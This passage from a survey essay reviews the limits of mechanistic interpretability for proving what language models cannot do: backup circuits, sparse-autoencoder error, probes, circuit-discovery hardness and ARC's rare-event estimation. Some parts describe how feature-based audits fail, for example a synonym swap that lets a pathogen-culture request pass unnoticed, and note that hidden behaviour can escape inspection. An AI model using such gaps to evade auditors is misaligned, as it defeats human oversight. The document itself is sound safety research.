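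In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove error bounds that hold for more than the prompts tested. They bound the gap between a layer's output and that of the simpler network interpretability researchers substitute for it, over a region containing all the vectors that result from swapping words for synonyms. In GPT-2, this certified gap was larger in the later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one substitute with the verifier's bound as part of the loss reduced the certified gap by about 90%. But verifiers cannot yet propagate the region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct a new region at each layer, and their bounds do not combine into a guarantee for the model.

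### Building a network that one can prove things about

If proofs about existing networks are too hard, researchers can change the networks. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani did this with a model the size of GPT-2 and two similar tasks: choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. In both, the model only has to find the opening symbol and match its type.

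Somani first replaced the components that are hardest to verify, including the normalisation steps and softmax, which was replaced with a function made of straight-line pieces. This made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. Somani then searched for small circuits that always matched the right answer, and tested each on prompts not used in the search. The bracket circuits got 247 of 256 new prompts right in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the third, the circuit got all 512 right, but only because it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got one of 512 prompts wrong.

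Somani therefore built an exact circuit instead of searching for one. Somani replaced a learned attention head with a short program that chooses where to attend based on the tokens and their positions, then trained only how the program's result enters the network, with the rest of the model frozen. The final circuit has three connections. The first MLP reads the token vectors, the program head copies the type of quotation mark, and the head's output goes to the logits. A verifier using exact fractions took about a minute to prove that the circuit chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if every entry of its final vector changes by up to 0.01. The verifier also found that each connection is necessary for half of the prompts.

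"Necessary" here refers to the circuit on its own. In the full model, before any program was in place, removing the two attention heads Somani had selected still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because the model had another way to get the answer. The finished version gave the same result. So even if a circuit is verified and every connection in it is proved necessary, the model may still be able to close quotations without it. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, and does not show that either would score higher than the rest of the vocabulary.

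Another way to get simpler circuits is to train models to have them from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works much like the one Somani built. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights in such models can be understood individually, unlike those in dense models.

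Sparse weights should also help with proofs, since worst-case errors can add up in far fewer ways in a neuron with three inputs than in one with a thousand. Gao and colleagues did not attempt such proofs. They tested their circuits by replacing everything else with its average value, which is much more lenient than pessimal ablation. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

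Gao and colleagues did use one of their circuits to predict a failure. The model determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, where a high average indicates nesting. In a long list, the same brackets are spread over more tokens, so the average falls. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed on the same lists.

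## What an incomplete explanation leaves open

Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict one failure. A bolder use is to remove the circuit that researchers found for a task and, if performance falls, conclude that the network can no longer do the task. That conclusion follows only if the network has no other mechanism for the task, their explanation of the circuit matches what the network computes, the explanation also holds on inputs that nobody examined, and no other part of the network takes over after the removal.

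Much of the evidence on these premises comes from one small task, in which a language model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

### What a fall in performance means

Removing parts of a network can lower its performance even if those parts contain nothing specific to the task. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answers. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, though the right answer stayed ahead. Zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the 12 selected neurons the values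 they take on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their values are nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that it had also removed knowledge of the capitals.

Yavuz got more specific effects with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, in 28 of 32 such cases. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Someone who tested only the *Lion King* question might have concluded that these neurons were the mechanism for two-step reasoning.

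### Parts that take over

Removing the parts of a network that produce a behavior may change that behavior surprisingly little. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

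McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect across the whole range of text used in pretraining, although the compensation is imperfect and noisy.

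A backup can be undetectable until the network needs it. Suppose a network has to output a positive number $s$ and computes

$$p=s,\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2p),\qquad n=\mathrm{ReLU}(-s),\qquad \text{output}=p+b+n$$

While $p$ works, $b$ and $n$ are both zero. Deleting either one changes nothing, and a small change in either would affect the output equally. But if someone sets $p$ to zero, $b$ becomes $s$ and makes the output correct again, while $n$ remains zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist. No score can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part if the score uses only each part's activity in the intact network, its influence on the output and the effect of deleting it alone. In this example, the formula for $b$ shows that it is a backup, but a real model's weights are harder to read.

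Their remedy is to remove the known mechanism first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. In GPT-2 small, this method ranks a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The method can still miss backups. If two backups could each do the whole job, deleting either one would change nothing even after the main mechanism was gone, so both would look irrelevant.

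Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation needs no dormant parts. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. For most of the units they tested, the contribution was close to a straight line:

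$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a unit has $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-3$. In the intact model it contributes −2, against the right verdict. When the main signal disappears, it contributes +1, so it appears to compensate for the loss, although it follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The size of the slope was also related to how well a unit's input weights lined up with the main neurons' output, so the weights give some indication of which units will compensate.

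On either account, the drop in performance after removing a part understates what that part was doing, and the model keeps more of the ability than its circuit diagram suggests. Other parts can also take over during further training, which may be one reason unlearned abilities tend to return under fine-tuning.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can also have several working circuits from the start. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each can be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. As they increased the layer size from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.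 Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

The removal argument depends less on the number of circuits than on whether they share a part. All 85 circuits end in the same output neuron, so deleting it disables them all. Because there are only six hidden neurons, the circuits almost certainly overlap elsewhere too.

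Circuits that produce the same behaviour have more room to differ in a large model. Suppose that 40 parts each add between 0 and 1 to a logit. These parts have $2^{40}$ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, and each subset's total lies between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into 40,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain at least 27 million subsets. If the right answer leads by more than 0.001 with one of those subsets, all of them produce the same prediction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses such nearly equal totals to prove that circuits with little overlap can match the same behaviour to within a small error.

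The circuit a researcher finds may depend on their settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many parts are involved. The statements disagreed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common was that it is in the late layers. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statements. The study covers one model and one task.

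*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats such differences as less important. In its experiments on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits made of different parts were functionally interchangeable. Mahale's circuits were not, since their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance. The dispute matters for explaining a model, but neither answer supports the removal argument. If the circuits are interchangeable, removing one may leave another that does the same job, and if they are not, the researcher may have removed the wrong one.

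Researchers can sometimes check for alternatives directly. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a set of heads as carrying the answer if copying its activity from another prompt reliably switched the model to that prompt's answer. They tested all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, and none was enough. The smallest such set has three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed, exactly one pair was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. However, the test examines intact models, so it could miss a backup that stays dormant until the pair is removed.

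### The error in a sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers tend to describe a model's activity with a sparse autoencoder instead. Like a crosscoder, but for a single layer, it approximates each internal vector $h$ by a sum $\hat h$ of a few features from its list, each with a readable label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP. The approximation leaves an error $e$:

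$$h=\hat h+e$$

An explanation in terms of features covers $\hat h$ but not $e$. One measure of what is missing is the share of the variance of $h$ left in $e$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives figures of about 11% for one layer and 15% for the next.

An error of 11% could still leave out an ability, because an ability need not take up much variance. If a vector has 1,000 independent entries that vary equally, each accounts for 0.1% of the variance, so an 11% error could leave out 110 of them. A single entry would be enough to record whether the prompt contains a password.

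The errors are large enough to affect performance. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that a Pythia model with one sparse autoencoder inserted predicted text about as well as an earlier version of itself that had seen only 10% of the training data. With a transcoder in place of one MLP, the figure was 25%. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a similar result, in which the error reduced performance as much as cutting the pretraining computation to a tenth. Whatever the model learned from the remaining nine tenths of training could depend at least partly on the error.

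The error is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the original vector. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so a longer list of features may not be enough to capture what is missing.

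The figures also depend on what researchers measure. Those who trace how features influence one another through a model often report what share of that influence passes through the errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this share and the unexplained variance measure different things, so a low value for one does not imply a low value for the other. A proof could not use either figure directly, because both are averages and a proof would have to allow for worst-case errors that compound from layer to layer.

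### Inputs that nobody examined

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits' outputs differed most from the full model's, rather than averaging over a sample of prompts. The Mary-and-John circuit and one for completing code documentation both failed to match the model on some ordinary examples of their own tasks.

Ladner and Althoff tested whether feature-based explanations stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Using autoencoders and transcoders for five model families (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen), they compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. They scored the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When they swapped one word for a synonym, the score, averaged over layers, could fall to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model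 and on whether they used an autoencoder or a transcoder. Those scores correspond to about 11 to 18 shared features out of 20. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 features were shared, and only about 2 in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. In one example, a synonym swap changed the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture to ones describing workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

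These tests can reveal a bad rewording but cannot rule out a worse one, so Ladner and Althoff also computed their certified gap for GPT-2. In layer 1, the autoencoder's error was typically below 1 in every coordinate. This is still large, because rewording a sentence changes the model's own vectors by similar amounts. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which must reproduce a computation, not just a vector.

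Retraining an autoencoder with the verifier's bound narrowed this gap but hardly made the list of features more stable. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stayed on the list throughout the region that contains the synonym swaps. The true number could be higher, because the verifier's bounds are not exact and most of the region does not correspond to any actual sentence.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym swaps, and an accurate explanation should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the instability that remains after retraining to this fragility. The changes in features therefore do not prove that the explanations were wrong, but someone who examined only the original sentence would still know little about which features the reworded one activates.

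Zhang and colleagues certified statements about attention, which researchers can read directly from the model, without a stand-in. Wang's circuit includes two heads in GPT-2's first layer that supposedly attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. For 60 prompts, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when the input vectors change slightly. At the smallest change they tried, they succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other.

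Their own counts suggest that inspecting single inputs could reveal this difference, though they say it could not. With the vectors unchanged, the more stable head attended to the expected token on all 60 prompts and the other on only 36. The certificates add information about how easily the attention shifts, but both heads failed at four times the smallest change. These changes do not reach even a single word swap, unlike the region that Ladner and Althoff used. Neither study offers a guarantee for all the inputs of a task.

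### Looking for a mechanism and finding none

A weaker argument skips the removal and concludes that the network cannot do a task because researchers looked for a mechanism for it and found none. Like an argument from failed prompts, it is weak because the search may have missed something. Researchers cannot yet fully explain even some very small models, so a failed search in a large one is not surprising. An autoencoder can also miss an ability altogether. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in may match the model closely and still have too few features to represent some unsafe behaviour.

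Many searches use probes, like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained to find hidden knowledge. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied what probes can reveal about small recurrent networks, which process input step by step and carry a state forward. Each round of the task presents a board with numbers in five slots, and the network must predict the probabilities of the next board. Those probabilities depend only on the total in slot 1 and on what happened in earlier rounds. After training, a linear probe could read the slot-1 total correctly 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5–10% of the time.

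Even if a probe can read a quantity, the network may not use it. Tsiokos trained other versions of the network to report all five totals through a separate output, which did not feed into the prediction. Connecting that output to the prediction reduced the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The disconnected networks had evidently computed information that would have prevented some of their mistakes. Tsiokos also tried to test directly whether the network used a quantity by swapping parts of the internal state between boards, but the swap disturbed other quantities, so the result was inconclusive. These results come from very small networks and one artificial family of tasks.

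A network can have information without using it, which weakens claims of inability in two ways. Removing the pathway a network uses may leave an unused one in place, and a little training might connect it. And if a probe finds nothing, the network may still store the quantity in a form the probe cannot detect. For example, a linear probe would miss the XOR of two inputs in a network that stores only the inputs themselves.

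He and colleagues provide a general theory of how much a finite number of experiments can establish. In each trial, the experimenter intervenes on the network and records what happens. Let $D^*$ measure how much information one trial provides, on average and with the best choice of experiments, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. To establish a claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, the average number of trials must be at least

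$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

The same formula applies to ordinary testing. Suppose that a network never succeeds in any trial, and the claim is that its success rate is below $\tau$. The most similar network for which this is false succeeds at rate $\tau$, and each failed trial provides $-\ln(1-\tau)\approx\tau$ units of information against that alternative. For $\alpha=0.05$ the formula gives about $3/\tau$ trials, which agrees with the $3/n$ bound. If the claim is instead that the network never succeeds, networks with small enough success rates can be arbitrarily similar to it, so $D^*=0$ and no number of trials is enough.

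Access to a network's internal units also matters. He and colleagues constructed two networks that have the same inputs and outputs at a given delay, although the signal passes through every unit in one and along a single path in the other. Behavioural tests at that delay cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Leaving a single unit unrecorded can make other questions about the mechanism unanswerable.

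They also tested the theory on language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims. Proving that a small set of heads carries an answer is comparatively easy, since finding one set that works is enough. They could also certify that some circuits had exactly two or three heads, which requires ruling out every smaller set among the heads considered. But proving that a network contains no mechanism for a task would require ruling out sets of every size. The theory applies to experimenters who learn about the network only from trials, so a proof based on the weights could still succeed where no experiment can.

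### The cost of a complete search

A set of neurons whose removal is certain to matter does have a precise definition. Call a circuit $C$ sufficient if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. The removal argument needs a set $S$ such that

$$S\cap C\ne\emptyset\quad\text{for every sufficient circuit } C$$

By definition, $S$ contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit. If the network could still behave as before without $S$, the remaining neurons would form a sufficient circuit with no member in $S$, which is a contradiction. So removing $S$ breaks the behaviour, whatever backups the network has. But this only means that the remaining network gives a different output on at least one input. It may still do the task on most of the others.

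*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding small sets of this kind is NP-hard for MLPs. Simpler problems are hard too. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on just one input is NP-hard, and that finding one close to the smallest is also hard. Keeping the network shallow does not generally help. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on all of them.

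If the number of candidate parts is small, one can try removing every combination of them to find out whether a behaviour on a given input survives any such removal. Yavuz did this for 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, and He and colleagues did it for 14 heads, which have 16,384. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, which is too many to try.

It is easy to find a sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron. One can delete neurons one by one until the output is wrong, which must happen at some point because the full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably does not. The circuit just before the last deletion is sufficient, and the last neuron deleted is essential to it, though the full network may well work without that neuron. The search takes at most one run per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit discovery methods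 succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

Cryptographic results add that networks can exist whose hidden behaviour no efficient inspection finds.

The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. ReLU verification is also NP-complete, yet verifiers proved useful properties of the aircraft networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, partly because current methods give inconsistent results. That evidence is not conclusive, since the inconsistency could come from the shortcuts in those methods, and the exhaustive searches of GPT-2's heads gave definite answers. But even if most networks are easy to search, someone claiming that a particular network cannot do something would have to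 show that it is one of them.

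## Estimates that assume the unexplained part is random

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst possible effect of its unexplained part. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit. In the worst case they all have the same sign and shift the logit by 10. But if the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the shift is typically about $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$, and the probability of a shift of +10 is only $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

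The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to develop methods that assume the unexplained part of a network behaves typically, rather than assuming the worst case as pessimal ablation does. These methods give estimates, which can be wrong. At best, they support a claim that a network does something less often than a stated rate.

### Independence until someone finds a connection

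Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC set out the underlying rule in 2022 and called it the presumption of independence. Under this rule, one treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes a small example. A circuit computes

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$$

where $\wedge$ means AND and each bit is 1 half the time. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so a first estimate for the whole circuit is $1/4\times1/4=1/16$. But both brackets contain $x_2$. The circuit outputs 1 when all three bits are 1, so the right answer is 1/8. One can make this correction by noticing the shared input, without running the circuit.

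A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced in this way from a network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses an example to show how such an estimate differs from one based on samples. Suppose that a first analysis of a network with $n$-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, and that the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic method must give $100/2^n$, because there is still no argument that the other inputs resemble these 100.

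The aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophes that are too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one catastrophe, which is 32 years at a billion runs a second. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, or fewer if someone understands what makes each condition true.

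### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat as a general method. If one runs a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, whatever the network is doing. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. In a first version, the estimator $G$ receives the weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ that is at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may take as long as about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M_\theta$, and must satisfy

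$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

This version has a loophole, since $\pi$ could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts, $c$ and $x$. The estimator has to find the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, and the inequality only has to hold on average over $c$. The explanation $\pi$ cannot depend on $c$, and it is too short to contain the answer for every $c$.

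A hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why ARC believes the principle. A simple analysis predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, so ARC expects it to have a cause that an explanation could describe. Perhaps several gates share an input. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those bits, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that the rest split evenly, which is slightly better than sampling.

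For rare events, however, matching sampling is a weak requirement. The variance of an event with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so an estimator that always answers zero satisfies the inequality as long as

$$p^2\le\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)$$

which holds for any $p$ up to about $\varepsilon^2$. With a budget of a billion runs, zero is therefore an acceptable answer for anything rarer than about one in a billion. ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. Any use of the method against rare catastrophes depends on this further hope.

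### Rare outputs of small language models

When ARC first tried to estimate rare events in language models, in 2024, the best methods still relied on sampling (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. The event was the model ranking a particular token first after a random input. The researchers chose tokens that the model ranked first for fewer than one in 100,000 inputs but more than about one in a billion. They measured the true rates with a billion runs, then gave each method a budget equivalent to about 100,000 runs.

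With that budget, plain sampling usually sees nothing. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which makes the event more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_p(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{event}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{event}}(x)$ is 1 if the event happens on input $x$ and 0 if not. If the event happens on an input that is 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, that input counts as only one ten-thousandth of an occurrence.

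ARC's best method based on the model's internals treated two parts of the network's final vector as independent. The researchers split the vector from each sample into $a$ and $b$, then combined every $a$ with every $b$. This turns 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial examples, and a sorting trick avoids computing them one by one. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. Hilton notes that the comparison is not entirely clean, because importance sampling used the model's gradients to choose $q$, while the method based on internals used only the end of the network.

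### Three tiny trained networks

ARC then turned to simpler cases. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The researchers spent most of their time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Such a network starts with a state of $h_0=0$ and updates it after each number:

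$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t+u\,x_t),\qquad \text{logits}=V h_n$$

The smallest network has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has ten parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand with

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the network reads the first number, its units hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After it reads the second, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The logits for the two positions are therefore $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher logit.

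The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The second logit minus the first equals $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which of six sectors of the plane contains the point $(x_0,x_1)$. In four sectors, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger to show that the answer is always right. The remaining two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, and there the coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}=2{,}048$. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore tilted slightly away from that line, by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The inputs are normally distributed, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

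$$\frac{2\times 1/4096}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac1{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The deduction takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC also uses this network to show what it would mean to understand a network fully. Its measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how unlikely the facts in an explanation would be by chance, and adds whatever surprise remains once one has the explanation. A fact that had one chance in $2^k$ of being true costs $k$ bits. For the ten-parameter network, the costs are:

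| What the explanation has to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten parameters, and whether each of four is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four sectors | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of two sectors | 22 bits |

The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation is nearly exact. Someone who expected the network to guess would accumulate more than 40 bits of surprise after 41 right answers in a row. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. This selection is hard to measure, but ARC considers 40 bits plausible for a network whose coefficients match so closely.

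Checking a deeper network sector by sector would not count as understanding it. The number of sectors grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

The next network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden units and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The researchers think they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure than with the first. Using what they learned, they built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

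ARC has not managed this for a network with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate, but has worked out what five of the units compute. One approximately holds the maximum of zero and all the numbers before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. The other three each hold the difference between the latest number and a maximum, and two of those maxima leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because, if it is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

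However, most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the hidden units with those of its hand-built network. The errors in its approximations also grew as the units became more complicated. ARC therefore has no estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling, which needs only ten thousand random lists to measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC wrote that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. In May 2026 it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

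### Wide networks before training

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In 2026 Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The task is to find the average output of an MLP with given random weights when the inputs are normally distributed.

Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the whole distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. If the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the unit's average output is

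$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,s$$

Multiplying these averages by the next layer's weights gives the average input to each of its units. This is exact for the first layer. In later layers, the inputs to each unit are only approximately normal, so the method also tracks how the units vary together and how their distributions depart from normal. It does this with statistics called cumulants. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and higher ones describe relations among three or more quantities. The method tracks as many orders of cumulants as the available computation allows and mostly ignores the rest, just as one ignores connections that nobody has pointed out.

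For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the best version needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations to bring the squared error down to about $\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports lower errors than sampling for compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sometimes the method reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. But the code is not optimised for real hardware, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling.

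It did even better on rare events. With a budget equivalent to $N$ samples, the estimate was sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than $1/N$, which would probably not appear in $N$ samples. This is some evidence for ARC's hope that mechanistic estimates can do more than match sampling, though only for networks without learned structure.

Training can make particular high-order relations important, and a method that tracks only the lower orders would miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC does not yet know how to do.

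### How sampling fared in the estimation challenge

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. To find improvements, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, started the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants wrote programs to estimate the average activations in a random network within a fixed number of operations, using any method. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling.

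In Phase 1 the networks had 32 layers of width 256. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how entrants started with an analytic method, then replaced it with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

Several entrants used fixed sets of directions that cover the sphere evenly instead of plain random samples. Only an input's direction needs sampling, because the networks have no bias terms and doubling an input therefore doubles every activation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling baseline with this approach. Choosing better directions may bring little further improvement. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026)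 describes another entrant's proof that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on one such set by more than about 0.02%.

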